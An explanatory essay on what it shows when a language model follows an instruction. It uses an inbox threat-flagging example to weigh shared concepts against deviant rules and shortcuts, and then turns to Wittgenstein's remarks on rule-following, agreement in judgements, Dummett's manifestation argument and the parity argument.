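# Evidence that an AI system grasps the concepts in an instruction

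## What following an instruction shows and what it leaves open

A large language model is a computer program that writes text a small piece at a time, using patterns learned from an enormous body of human writing. Most people know these models as assistants that carry out instructions typed in ordinary words. Those words express concepts, such as a threat, a summary or a polite tone, and the person who wrote the instruction relies on the model to apply them roughly as another person would. Philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers disagree about what it shows when the model does so. The model may have the same concepts as the writer, different concepts that happen to have matched the writer's so far, or no concepts at all. Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a version of this problem about human beings in his remarks on following rules and obeying orders.

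### Eight messages and three hypotheses

Suppose the manager of a housing charity tells a model that sorts the office inbox to "flag every message that contains a threat." For a month, the staff agree with its decision on every message. At least three hypotheses are consistent with this agreement.

The model may share the manager's concept. *ThreatCore* (Bruni, Bardazzi and Tesconi, 2026), a collection of messages for testing threat detectors, defines a threat as a statement meant to announce harm, injury or punishment to a target, mainly to intimidate or coerce. The definition does not limit the harm to physical harm.

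The model may instead follow a deviant rule, one that gives the intended answers on every case seen so far but different answers on other cases. Here, that rule is to flag only threats of physical harm.

The system may instead use a shortcut, a surface feature that gives right answers without requiring the concept. For example, it might flag any text that contains a hostile word such as "kill", "hurt", "hate", "idiot" or "liar".

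| Message | Shared concept | Physical harm only | Hostile words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open threat: "Pay me by Friday or I will hurt you." | flag | flag | flag |
| Polite threat: "Such a pretty wooden house. What a pity if it caught fire one night." | flag | flag | leave |
| Polite blackmail: "I would much rather not send your wife the photographs. Do sign today." | flag | leave | leave |
| Rude blackmail: "Resign, you liar, or the press will hear about your debts." | flag | leave | flag |
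| Quoted threat: "Someone left a note on my car: 'I will kill you.' Whom do I call?" | leave | leave | flag |
| Angry complaint: "You idiots lost my form again. I hate this office." | leave | leave | flag |
| Joke: "Touch my last biscuit and I'll kill you. Home by six, love." | leave | leave | flag |
| Warning: "Stay away from that cable, it could kill you." | leave | leave | flag |

The open threat can't distinguish the three hypotheses, since all of them predict a flag. Ordinary messages about rent or opening hours can't either, since all three predict no flag. The complaint, the joke and the warning can show whether the system uses the shortcut, but only the polite blackmail can separate the shared concept from the physical-harm rule, however many messages of the other kinds are added. Together, the blackmail and the cable warning are enough to tell all three hypotheses apart, though they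 don't exclude every other possible rule. Saul Kripke's "quus", a rule that matches addition up to a point and then departs from it, illustrates the general problem that any finite set of cases fits more than one rule.

Most of these differences are hard to see in an overall score. Suppose an inbox has 1,000 messages: 973 ordinary ones, 20 open threats like the one in the table, and one of each of the other seven. A model with the shared concept gets all 1,000 right, one using the physical-harm rule gets 998, and one using the hostile-word shortcut gets 994. Philosophers call it underdetermination when the evidence fits more than one hypothesis equally well. Here the fit is not quite equal, but nobody reading the score would notice the difference.

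The table makes the quoted note look clearer than it is. In one sense the message does contain a threat, and a police desk would want to see it. The table uses a narrower reading, which requires the sender to be the one making the threat. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) applies the same criterion in a rubric for judging whether a model's replies threaten the user. The rubric counts veiled threats and "do this or else" conditionals, but excludes threats by third parties that the writer only reports.

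The two rivals to the shared concept have real counterparts. Perspective is a widely used automatic service for scoring abusive comments. Documentation for the *perspective package*, software that queries it, describes the service's threat label as covering an intention to inflict "pain, injury, or violence", which excludes blackmail. When Bruni and colleagues ran the service on their collection, it caught 22 per cent of explicit threats and 0.5 per cent of implicit ones. The narrow label can't fully explain these results, because the service missed most explicit threats of violence, which the label covers. A cautious cut-off probably caused many of the misses.

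Human labellers have sometimes built the shortcut into the data. Bruni and colleagues relabelled older collections under their own definition, and they kept 93 of the 1,193 tweets that one collection had listed as non-sexist threats. Most of the rest were insults, so a model that learned "threat" from the original labels would have learned something close to "hostile".

Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, tested whether current models make these mistakes, using the same principle as the table. They gave four models from 2024 and 2025 one moderation criterion at a time, such as hostile wording or the author's harmful intent. They separately analysed the texts on which two criteria call for different labels, because only those texts show which criterion a model is applying. In their toy example, a model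 that ignores the criterion labels two texts in three correctly under each of two criteria, but only one in three correctly under both.

The models tended to over-flag joking, quoted and incidental harsh language and to miss implicit hostility. On a set of public web comments, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92 per cent under the intent criterion but found only a quarter of the comments that met it. The reference labels came from applying fixed thresholds to another model's scores, with human checks on a sample, so some of the disagreement may be due to errors in the labels.

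### How a model comes to follow instructions

In the first stage of training, software splits documents into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. The result is a base model. According to Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, the model acquires an approximation to how language continues in a given context, not a table of canned answers. A base model that receives the manager's sentence might flag messages, but it might equally well write three more similar instructions, because people also write lists of instructions.

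Developers then train the base model further on instructions paired with good responses, a step called instruction tuning. Next, human raters compare or grade the model's outputs, and developers train it to produce the preferred kind more often. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes a more recent stage, in which models learn to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Much of this training uses reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums or code that must pass tests. It strengthens whatever led to the attempts that passed.

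All of these stages reward outputs. A rater who sees the open threat correctly flagged gives the same mark whichever of the three hypotheses is true, so the training pushes toward the shared concept only as far as the examples include cases like the blackmail. But prediction doesn't necessarily produce only shortcuts, because a simple objective can lead to complicated means of meeting it. Keller and Eisenmann make this point by comparing prediction to evolution, which selects only for survival and reproduction but has produced animals that defend territory and form social bonds. The training history therefore doesn't show which hypothesis is true.

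Lin makes two further points that affect how to interpret any test. First, instruction tuning and preference training change the same weights that hold what the model learned from text, so the original model does not remain intact beneath the later training. Second, a commercial product adds hidden instructions, search tools and separate filters around the model. If the charity's software passes every message through a hostile-word filter before it reaches the model, the mistakes on jokes and warnings come from the filter.

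### Concept, grasp, competence

A thinker uses a concept to sort cases and to draw inferences, and the eight messages test only the sorting. Someone with the concept of a threat can also infer that the blackmailer wants a signature, that the danger probably ends once the signature arrives, and that a blackmailer with no photographs is bluffing but has still made a threat. A model could sort the messages perfectly and get all of these inferences wrong.

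To grasp a concept is to have it and be able to use it, not merely to produce outputs that fit it. Views differ on what this takes. Mitchell and Krakauer (2023), in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*, describe concepts as internal mental models of categories, situations and events, which assumes from the start that concepts are inside the head or the machine. Grasp may also come in degrees. *The end of radical concept nativism* (2025) argues, against the philosopher Jerry Fodor, that people can possess a concept to a greater or lesser degree, and that a simple yes or no is too crude to explain how they learn.

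An appropriate response is one that competent human judges accept as carrying out the instruction, however it was produced. The physical-harm rule could therefore produce appropriate responses all month. The judges don't have to be unanimous. The two people who labelled the older collections for Bruni and colleagues reached an agreement of 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. That is very high, but they still differed on some messages.

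Linguists distinguish competence, what a system is able to do in principle, from performance, what it does under limits of memory, attention or length. A model that has the concept of a threat may still overlook one deep in a very long file. Keller and Eisenmann describe a subtler case from 2023, in which Tomer Ullman took a standard puzzle about a person misled by the label on a bag, made the bag transparent, and found that GPT-3.5 often still answered as though the person were misled. When later researchers stated in the text that people can see into a transparent bag, many such errors disappeared. The errors that disappeared came from a gap in knowledge about bags, so they were weaker evidence against the models' grasp of belief than they had seemed.

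A system can also perform well on a test without having the competence the test is meant to measure. Mitchell and Krakauer describe an early example, in which the model BERT came close to human scores on a test of reasoning about arguments. Researchers then noticed that words such as "not" helped to predict the right answer. When they rebuilt the test without that clue, BERT's score fell to roughly the level of guessing.

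### What grasp is, and what is evidence of it

Suppose the charity's model handles all eight messages correctly, and hundreds more of each kind. Two people can accept this and still disagree about whether the model grasps what a threat is. They may weigh the evidence differently or have different ideas of what it is supposed to show.

Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding* (2026), compare two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a finite list of measurements and gets 83 per cent of a test right. EQUATION multiplies half the acceleration due to gravity by the square of the time, and gets only 76 per cent because this formula ignores air resistance. "Dr Benchmark" holds that test performance is at least part of what understanding is, and ranks LOOK-UP higher. "Dr Decode" treats the score as indirect evidence of what is going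 on inside the program, and ranks EQUATION higher. More testing of the same kind won't settle their disagreement, because they already agree on the results.

Someone who identifies grasp with behaviour need not credit LOOK-UP with it. Given a time that is missing from the list, EQUATION produces an answer and LOOK-UP doesn't, and a behavioural account can count that wider ability as the understanding. But an ability covers cases nobody has tried, so someone has to judge how far the observed successes extend. Even people who hold that grasp is entirely a matter of behaviour may therefore have good reason to look inside the machine for evidence of what it would do in those cases. People who think grasp is something internal, meanwhile, mostly rely on behaviour to detect it.

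A model that follows the physical-harm rule has a different concept from the intended one, that of a threat of violence, rather than no concept at all. It misses blackmail however the blackmailer words it. A model that uses the hostile-word shortcut makes mistakes that depend on wording. Replacing "kill" with "be fatal to" in the cable warning removes the flag, although the situation is the same. Rewording a message while keeping its content is therefore one practical way to tell the two apart. The distinction may be less clear for very large models. Mitchell and Krakauer ask whether "shortcut" is still the right word once a vast system of correlations does everything that human understanding does, or whether that would be a new, nonhuman form of understanding.

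The three hypotheses also assume that a single rule produces the flags. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, doubt this. They describe language models as many parallel mechanisms that vary in reliability and reinforce, duplicate or outweigh one another. A model might have both something like the concept of a threat and a hostile-word detector, and the influence of each could vary from message to message.

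### Where the debate stands

Mitchell and Krakauer report a 2022 survey in which 480 language researchers split 51 to 49 per cent on whether some model trained only on text could, in principle, understand language in a nontrivial sense. Several survey papers from 2026 have moved away from this yes-or-no question. Chen and colleagues want any claim of understanding to specify the system, what it supposedly understands, and which account of understanding the claim relies on. Lin says current models have functional understanding, roughly the ability to use information appropriately across tasks, but not embodied or experiential understanding.

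Some practitioners would rely on the model's track record without asking what it has grasped. Queloz and Beckmann object that a track record helps with a new case only if the earlier cases resemble it in the respects that matter. The charity's month of correct flags is reassuring about next week's blackmail letter if the model sorts by threat, but it is very weak evidence if the model sorts by violence. Knowing which resemblances matter therefore requires knowing what the model has grasped.

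There are four competing views of what it takes to grasp a concept. The first is that agreement in use is enough, so a model that keeps applying "threat" as competent speakers do has the concept. The second, sceptical view is that no finite amount of agreement settles which concept a model has, because some other rule will always fit the same record of use. The third is that having a concept requires contact with the world or a place in a community. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports the argument that models may inherit that place from the people whose writing they were trained on. The fourth is that the model's internal workings must be right. For Queloz and Beckmann, this means that its mechanisms must mirror the structure of the subject matter and control the output.

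## What Wittgenstein said about rules, orders and agreement in judgements

Ludwig Wittgenstein was an Austrian philosopher who taught at Cambridge and died in 1951. *Philosophical Investigations* (Wittgenstein, 1953) consists mostly of short numbered remarks, which readers cite by number, as in §2. Many of them are exchanges in which a voice, usually in quotation marks, proposes something tempting and Wittgenstein answers it, so readers can easily mistake a view he is attacking for his own.

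### Builders and pupils

In §2 Wittgenstein imagines a builder whose language has only four words: "block", "pillar", "slab" and "beam". The builder calls one out, and an assistant brings the stone he has learnt to bring at that call. In §6 Wittgenstein asks whether someone who acts on "Slab!" in the right way doesn't thereby understand it. His answer is qualified. Pointing at a slab while saying the word helps to produce the understanding, but with different training the same pointing would have produced a quite different understanding. He compares a brake lever, which is a brake lever only as part of the whole mechanism and, separated from it, "may be anything, or nothing". One correct flag from the charity's model is similar, because what it counts as depends on what else the model does with the word "threat".

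The orders get harder from §143, where a teacher tells a pupil to write down the natural numbers. The teacher guides the pupil's hand at first, then leaves him to go on alone. One pupil writes the figures in no order at all, and communication stops there. Another writes 1, 0, 3, 2, 5, 4, and we are tempted to say that he has understood, but wrongly. Wittgenstein says that no sharp line separates random mistakes from systematic ones. In §145 he says that even if a pupil gets everything right, nobody can state how far he must go before we can say that he has mastered the system.

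An objector in §146 says that writing numbers only applies one's understanding, and that the understanding itself is a state from which the correct use comes. Wittgenstein tests this idea in §151 with a man who watches someone write 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 and exclaims "Now I can go on!" Perhaps the man tried out formulas and hit on *n*² + *n* − 1, which gives 29 for the fifth term (25 + 5 − 1). Perhaps he noticed that the differences are 4, 6, 8, 10. He may just have thought "I know that series", or he may have said nothing and written the next number.

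None of these events is the understanding. The formula could occur to someone who didn't understand it (§152), and even an event that occurred in every case need not be the understanding (§153). The circumstances entitle the man to his exclamation. He has learnt algebra and used such formulas before, and experience shows a connection between thinking of the formula and actually continuing the series (§179). Wittgenstein calls the exclamation a "signal" rather than a description of a mental state, and says we judge whether the man used it rightly by what he goes on to do (§180).

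What the man does next is a criterion of whether he understands. In this sense, a criterion counts as a reason for saying that someone understands because of what "understand" means, not because anyone has discovered that the two go together. But we don't apply criteria mechanically. If the man says he can go on and then gets stuck, we sometimes say that he was mistaken and sometimes that he could have done it a moment earlier (§181). In §236 Wittgenstein mentions calculating prodigies who get the right answer but can't say how, and asks, without answering, whether we should deny that they calculate.

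Wittgenstein doesn't deny that there is machinery behind what people do. In §149 he considers someone who calls knowing the alphabet a state of an apparatus, perhaps the brain. He says that person ought to have a second criterion for the state, namely knowledge of how the apparatus is built, apart from what it does. Nobody needs this knowledge to find out whether a child knows the alphabet. Researchers can examine the inside of a language model, so a second criterion is at least possible there. But the argument of §153 implies that anyone who found a mechanism would still have to explain why it should be called understanding.

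### The pupil who writes 1004

By §185 the pupil has mastered the natural numbers, judged by the usual tests. The teacher trains him to obey orders of the form "+*n*" and checks his work up to 1000. When told to continue "+2" beyond 1000, the pupil writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher protests, and the pupil answers that he went on in the same way. Repeating the old examples doesn't help, because he thinks he is following them. Wittgenstein suggests that the pupil naturally takes the order as we would take an order to add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000 and 6 up to 3000. He compares the pupil to someone who responds to pointing by looking from the fingertip towards the wrist.

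Wittgenstein agrees in §187 that the teacher meant the pupil to write 1002 after 1000, but only in a modest sense. If someone had asked the teacher what comes after 1000, he would have said 1002, just as a person may say truly that he would have jumped in if somebody had fallen into the water. The teacher didn't think of that step when he gave the order, let alone every other step, such as the one from 1866 to 1868. In §188 Wittgenstein criticises the idea that the teacher's mind somehow flew ahead and took every step before the pupil reached it. He says in §190 that the way we always use a formula and the way we learn to use it, for example, show how someone means it.

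The same idea misleads people about machines. We derive from a drawing of a machine exactly how its parts must move, and the movements seem to be already in the drawing. Real parts can bend, break off or melt (§193), and anyone predicting how an actual machine will move keeps this in mind. The drawing determines the movements only because we have learnt to read it in a certain way.

### Interpretations and customs

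The pupil's answer suggests a general worry, which a voice states in §198, that whatever someone does agrees with the rule on some interpretation. For example, the series 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 fits the formula *n*² + *n* − 1. It also fits that formula with (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4)(*n* − 5) added, because the product is zero for each of the first five terms. The simpler formula gives 41 as the sixth term and the longer one gives 161. Someone might offer a further rule for choosing between the formulas, but people could interpret that rule in more than one way too. Wittgenstein says that an interpretation hangs in the air along with what it interprets.

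In §201 he states the resulting paradox. If people can interpret a rule so that any action accords with it, then no rule determines what to do. They could equally interpret the rule so that any action conflicts with it, so there would be neither accord nor conflict. Saul Kripke's sceptic starts from this passage. But Wittgenstein immediately calls the paradox a misunderstanding, which comes from giving one interpretation after another, each of which satisfies us until we think of the next. He replies that "there is a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation", and that people exhibit it in actual cases, in what they call obeying the rule and going against it. He would restrict the word "interpretation" to replacing one expression of a rule with another.

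A walker who comes to a signpost doesn't first consider whether the pointed end or the blunt end gives the direction. Her training makes her turn the right way. But training explains only how she came to follow signposts, and Wittgenstein adds that a person goes by a signpost only where there is a regular use of signposts, a custom. He says in §199 that there could not have been only one occasion in history on which somebody obeyed a rule or understood an order. In §202 he says that obeying a rule is a practice, so thinking that one is obeying a rule is not the same as obeying it.

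Wittgenstein describes a man who feels guided but lacks the practice (§237). The man runs one point of a pair of compasses along a line while the other point draws a second line. He opens and closes the compasses as he goes, with apparent precision, watching the first line as if it determined what he did. Onlookers find no regularity in this and can't learn his way of doing it. Wittgenstein thinks we might really say here that the line seems to intimate to him which way to go, but that it is not a rule.

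### Orders and carrying them out

In §206, Wittgenstein compares following a rule to obeying an order, because people are trained to react to an order in a particular way. He then asks who is right if two people react differently to the same order and training. Instead of answering directly, he imagines an explorer in a country with an unknown language, and asks when she would say that the people there gave orders, understood them, obeyed them or rebelled against them. She has to rely on the behaviour that human beings have in common. In §207, he imagines that the people carry on ordinary activities and make sounds like speech, but that the sounds have no regular connection to their actions. If someone gags one of them, their actions still fall into confusion, so the sounds have some effect. He says there isn't enough regularity here for us to call it language.

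Wittgenstein returns to orders in §§431–433. An imagined speaker says that there is a gulf between an order and its execution, which only an act of understanding can fill, because the order itself is just sounds or ink marks. If I want someone to raise his arm, I can raise mine to show him, but he still has to know that he is meant to make the same movement. I can point from myself to him and make encouraging gestures, but each gesture is another sign he has to understand. Wittgenstein suggests that a sign seems dead only when we consider it by itself, and that it is alive in use.

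In §460 Wittgenstein imagines a man who is told to bring a yellow flower and justifies his choice by saying that this one gave him a feeling of satisfaction after he heard the order. The natural reply is that nobody told him to bring whatever would give him that feeling. Executing an order means doing what was ordered (§458). By the same reasoning, a response can please the person who gave an instruction without carrying it out.

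### Agreement in judgements

Wittgenstein observes in §240 that disputes don't break out among mathematicians over whether someone has obeyed a rule, and he counts this as part of the framework on which the working of language rests. An imagined objector in §241 says that he is letting human agreement decide what is true and false. He replies that what people say is true or false, and that they agree in the language they use. This is agreement "in form of life", not in opinions. By a form of life he means, roughly, the shared ways of acting that the use of words is part of. Two members of the charity's staff may have different opinions about whether a tenant's letter was a threat, but they can argue about it because they already treat a great many other messages alike.

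In §242, Wittgenstein says that if language is to be a means of communication, people must agree in judgements as well as in definitions. A judgement here applies words to a particular case, as in "this is red" or "that was a threat". Definitions aren't enough, because someone might be able to replace a word with other words without knowing when to apply any of them. For example, two employees might both be able to recite the definition of a threat that Bruni and colleagues use, which is based on intimidating or coercing a target, but one of them might regard every request for a receipt as coercion. Neither could then tell the other anything by calling a message a threat, even though their definitions match.

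Wittgenstein compares this with measurement. He distinguishes describing a method of measurement from obtaining and stating results, but says that what we call measuring depends partly on "a certain constancy in results of measurement".

Suppose ten people measure the same door with steel tapes. They all accept the same method: hook the tape over the top edge, run it straight down and read the figure at the bottom. Nine of them get between 198.0 and 198.2 centimetres, and the tenth gets 189. He has probably swapped two digits, and will probably find his mistake if he measures again. Because the results are usually so steady, an odd one stands out as an error.

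Suppose that they get 198, 143, 310, 87 and so on, and that each of them gets a new figure at every attempt, although nobody departs from the method and the door seems the same. They still share a definition of the centimetre, but no joiner could cut a replacement door from their figures. They would be carrying out the steps of measuring, but it would be hard to say what they were measuring. Hauptli (2014), in *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations*, links §242 to a similar example in §142. Shopkeepers price cheese by weighing it, and the procedure would lose its point if lumps of cheese often grew or shrank for no obvious reason.

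Wittgenstein says that bringing in agreement in judgements "seems to abolish logic", but denies that it does. Constant results are part of what makes an activity measuring, but they don't make the result true, so there is no need to fear that the majority decides how tall the door is. Suppose all ten tapes come from a faulty batch, with the marks one per cent too close together. All ten people read 200 centimetres and are wrong, as anybody with a good tape can show them.

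### Necessary for communication, but is it enough?

Wittgenstein says in §242 that communication requires agreement in judgements. It doesn't follow that agreement is sufficient for communication, just as it doesn't follow from a fire's need for oxygen that oxygen is sufficient for a fire. Inferring shared concepts from communication takes a further step, because Wittgenstein is discussing communication by means of language in §242 and doesn't mention concepts.

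The pupil of §185 shows that agreement on a finite run of cases isn't enough, because he and his teacher agree in every judgement that anyone has checked until he passes 1000. Section 242 doesn't settle whether agreement over every case that could arise would be enough. People who think it would be can appeal to other remarks, above all §43, the source of the slogan "meaning is use". But Wittgenstein restricts that remark to a large class of cases, and Hauptli reports the political theorist Hanna Pitkin's view that the translation should say meaning can be "explained" as use, not "defined" as use.

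The condition is more useful when agreement fails. If a model applied "threat" to messages at random, the staff couldn't use that word to communicate with it, however well it recited the definition. A systematic difference is less clear-cut. In §143 Wittgenstein says a teacher might wean the pupil from his systematic mistake, or accept the pupil's way and try to teach the usual one as a variant of it. He asks only for "a certain constancy", not unanimity. The two labellers who worked for Bruni and colleagues could talk to each other about threats despite their few differences.

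### What the agreement does

Commentators who accept that agreement is necessary still disagree about its role. On one reading, people have to react alike for there to be a practice of adding 2 at all. Given the practice, though, 1002 is right because the rule requires it, and nobody has to mention other people's agreement to justify writing it. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker, who wrote a long commentary on the *Investigations*, are the best-known defenders of this reading. The cheese example fits it well, because the seller sets the price by what the scale shows and doesn't have to mention that cheese keeps its size.

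Williams (2024), in *The Bridge from Language to Mind*, gives agreement a larger role, as part of what correctness consists in. She holds that agreement in applying a rule is part of the scaffolding of language and fixes how the rule applies. Her model is the standard metre, the metal bar in Paris that once set the unit. The bar had to be rigid and marked, and people had to share a procedure for using it. They then used it to measure other things, and it made no sense to ask whether the bar itself was a metre long. Williams thinks some judgements calibrate language in a similar way. On such a view, calling a ripe tomato red is part of what sets the standard for "red", and a person who sincerely refuses to call it red is using a different standard. She concedes that judgements aren't as rigid as the bar. It is also unclear which judgements set the standard. Calling the open threat in the charity's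 inbox a threat looks like a good candidate, but calling the quoted note a threat does not, because that case is open to dispute.

Others hold that an answer is correct because the community accepts it. Kripke's Wittgenstein comes close to this view. *Following According to a Rule Is FUNDAMENTAL to Our Language-Game* (Child, 2024) quotes a 1939 lecture that seems to support it. In the lecture, Wittgenstein imagines tailors introducing "boo" as the name of a colour, and says that to know its meaning is to use it as other people do, while "in the right way" means nothing. The reply in §241 and the ten faulty tapes both count against the view where truth is concerned. A defender could retreat to the claim that the community settles only what words mean, but another passage that Child quotes raises a difficulty even for this. A statute book and a work of anthropology may both describe what happens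 to thieves, but a judge uses only the statute book to pass sentence. Similarly, a report that everybody writes 1002 is not yet a rule requiring anybody to write it.

Suppose that tomorrow everyone, mathematicians included, writes 1004 after 1000 and finds it obvious. If the community decides what is correct, 1004 is now correct. If agreement is only background, people have adopted a new rule, and the old one still requires 1002. On Williams's account, the standard itself seems to have changed, so nobody has a shared measure by which to call 1004 a mistake. The word "partly" in §242 is hard to reconcile with the first two readings. On the first, the community's verdict would have to determine correctness completely, and on the second, agreement wouldn't help determine what we call measuring at all. Williams's account therefore has some advantage on this one remark, if she can say which judgements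 set the standard.

None of this explains why people agree. According to a review of *Experience and the Growth of Understanding*, the philosopher David Hamlyn argued that knowledge would be impossible without agreement in judgements, and that such agreement implies common reactions, attitudes, wants and interests. Even if he is right about people, something without wants or interests might reach the same judgements in another way.

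### Whether using a word is following a rule

Wittgenstein's remarks about the pupil who is supposed to follow a rule for a number series, and the walker who follows a signpost, apply directly to a word like "threat" only if using a word is itself following a rule. Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss deny that Wittgenstein thought it was in his later work. As Child presents their argument, Wittgenstein held this view in the early 1930s but gave it up because he could find no satisfactory account of how a rule guides a speaker. On their reading, a rule can guide someone only if an expression of the rule is involved in what she does. But any expression is open to several interpretations, so the regress of §198 begins. He therefore came to hold that the practice of applying a word determines its meaning, and he kept rules only as an analogy.

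Child replies that §198 targets interpretations, not rules. The signpost does determine which way to go, and it can do so without an interpretation. Rules and use also don't compete to determine meaning. Chess is the game it is because of its rules, and it has those rules because people play by them. He also cites a note from the early 1940s about calling a flower red, in which Wittgenstein writes, "Following according to the rule is FUNDAMENTAL to our language-game." Glüer and Wikforss rely on a late remark that "the rule is not needed". In context, this is about an extra rule for telling when a calculation couldn't possibly be mistaken, and Wittgenstein goes on to say that we do calculate according to a rule. They also cite a late passage in which one German word may mean either "analogy" or "correspondence", and Child takes no position on which translation is right. Child has the better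 case on the texts he discusses.

In §211 Wittgenstein says that my reasons will soon give out and then I shall act without reasons. This raises the philosophical problem of what separates a person who follows a rule from one who merely does what happens to fit it. Child answers that someone who writes 1002 after 1000 does have a reason, which is that "add 2" requires it. If we ask her why it requires that, she can say something about doing the same at each step but nothing more, and she still has her original reason. She also needn't be able to state the rule. Child once came across the phrase "cometh the caring people of Chicago" and knew that it was wrong before he worked out that "cometh" is singular.

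Child contrasts her with a parrot or a machine that produces the same numbers with no sense that 1004 would be wrong. It conforms to the rule but doesn't follow it. Child stipulates that his machine has no idea of rules, though, so the example can't show that every machine is like that. If asked, a language model will generally reject 1004, correct it and state the rule. Those outputs don't prove much by themselves, since a trainer could teach the parrot to squawk at 1004 too. Child accepts that nobody can explain what it is to follow a rule without some circularity, and he sees nothing wrong with that. But this leaves his distinction without an independent test to apply to the model. The condition in §242 doesn't depend on this dispute, because Wittgenstein requires agreement in judgements there, whether or not the people who make them are following rules for their words.

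## The view that agreement in judgements is enough

Wittgenstein holds that communication through language requires agreement in judgements. A bolder view is that agreement, if it extends far enough, is all it takes to share a concept. Defenders of this view require more agreement than a month of correct flags. Suppose the charity's model agrees with the staff in everything people ordinarily do with the word "threat". It explains why the biscuit message is a joke. When a clerk marks an angry complaint as a threat, the model objects and gives a reason that he accepts. When he points out a threat that it missed because the sender used local slang, it admits the mistake and gets later messages in that slang right. It also agrees with the staff when they test it on kinds of message that nobody has discussed before.

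People who think agreement in judgements is enough treat having a concept like being fluent in Italian. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) contrasts such fluency with having a cold. A cold has a hidden cause, so a boy can cough and complain convincingly without having one. But if Pietro has chatted for an hour in perfect Italian, it would be silly to say that he is only faking fluency to win a scholarship. Similarly, if someone denies that a model has a concept but can't point to a message it would misjudge or an explanation it would get wrong, it is hard to see what they are denying.

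The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michael Dummett* recounts a similar thought from Wittgenstein. Two philosophers teach their children to talk about chairs and tables in the same way, except that one child learns to add that physical objects exist independently of our perceptions and the other learns to deny it. Wittgenstein asks whether this is more than a difference of "battle-cry".

In the weak form of this view, a system shares our concept if it has agreed with us on many varied cases. In the strong form, it shares our concept if it would agree with us in every case that could arise, tried or not. A model that flags only threats of physical harm can meet the weak condition as long as nobody sends any blackmail, but it fails the strong one because it would miss blackmail if someone sent it.

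### Dummett's argument from communication

Michael Dummett, an Oxford philosopher, took from Wittgenstein the idea that understanding a word is being able to use it correctly. *The Philosophical Basis of Intuitionistic Logic* (Dummett, 1978), which is about mathematics, is the classic statement of his manifestation argument. Applied to the word "threat", the argument goes roughly as follows.

1. People can communicate what "threat" means. A learner can pick it up from a teacher, and the teacher can tell that she has.
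2. All that either of them has to go on is what the other says and does.
3. So everything that belongs to the meaning of "threat" must be able to show in the use of the word.
4. So two speakers who would use "threat" alike in every possible case mean the same by it.
5. Anyone who means by "threat" what we mean by it has our concept of a threat.
6. So a system that would use "threat" as we do in every possible case has our concept.

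Dummett was partly reacting to L. E. J. Brouwer, a Dutch mathematician who held that statements of arithmetic report constructions that each mathematician carries out in his own mind. Dummett took Brouwer's revision of logic seriously, but he objected that this account of arithmetic seems to make the meaning of a mathematical term accessible to only one person. He also accepted the consequence for machines, writing in 1976 that if a robot behaved in just the ways essential to a language speaker, we could credit it with implicit knowledge of the language "with as much right as to a human speaker", however different its internal mechanisms were.

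The step from 3 to 4 is open to doubt, because a sign of something can be different from the thing itself. A doctor can tell from a rash that a child has measles, but measles is an infection, not a rash. Similarly, a teacher might infer from the learner's use of "threat" that she has grasped it, and nearly always be right, although the grasp is a state that lies behind the use. Dummett can reply that two people might then agree in every possible use of a word and still mean different things by it. Nothing either of them could do would reveal the difference, so it could never affect communication, and there is little reason to call it a difference in meaning.

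That reply is a good one about the meaning of words in a shared language, but it is less convincing about concepts, if a concept is what a thinker uses to sort cases and draw inferences. Two thinkers might then reach the same results with different concepts. Step 5 has to rule out this possibility, although it looks like a harmless link between words and concepts, and Dummett's point about communication gives no reason to rule it out.

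*Misconstruals Made Manifest* (Wright 1989) reports the philosopher Simon Blackburn's complaint that Dummett's arguments lack an opponent who is both vulnerable to them and interesting. The complaint seems fair here. The argument counts against the view that the meaning of "threat" is a private mental object, but few people hold that view. It does little to undermine the much more plausible view that understanding is an inner state which normally reveals itself in use.

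Dummett's main purpose was different, and his whole position has an unwelcome consequence. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If people's understanding of the conjecture has to show in how they use it, then understanding it seems to consist in being able to recognise a proof or a counterexample. Dummett concluded that we have no guarantee that the conjecture is either true or false. A defender of the agreement view may not have to accept that conclusion. According to Vignolo, the slogan that meaning is use can be read in two ways, and only the reading that explains meaning in terms of truth ties truth to what people can find out.

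### The argument from parity

The charity's manager decided that her new clerk knew what a threat was after watching him deal with some messages and talking a few of them over with him. She never examined his brain. The parity argument applies the same standard to machines.

1. We credit other people with the concept of a threat on their behaviour alone, and we are right to do so.
2. If behaviour justifies this in one case, the same behaviour justifies it in another, unless we know of a relevant difference.
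3. The model behaves as the clerk does, and we know of no relevant difference.
4. So we are justified in crediting the model with the concept.

In *Large Language Models*, van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023) defend the first half of this. They point out that anyone who denies that another agent, human or machine, "really" understands is making a claim about states that nobody can observe from outside.

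The usual objection is that the manager relies on more than the clerk's behaviour. She knows from her own case that people who talk sensibly about threats have the concept, and she knows that the clerk is also human, with a similar brain and childhood. His behaviour therefore probably has the same sort of cause as hers. She doesn't have this reason to think that the model's behaviour does too.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block describes a case that limits this objection. Suppose we meet Martians, learn their languages, trade with them, write for their journals and enjoy their films. Later, psychologists from both planets find that Martian minds work quite differently from ours. Block says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that the Martians aren't intelligent. A shared biology therefore isn't necessary for having concepts, but it can still make the inference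 safer, just as testing a drug on people gives better evidence about other people than testing it on mice.

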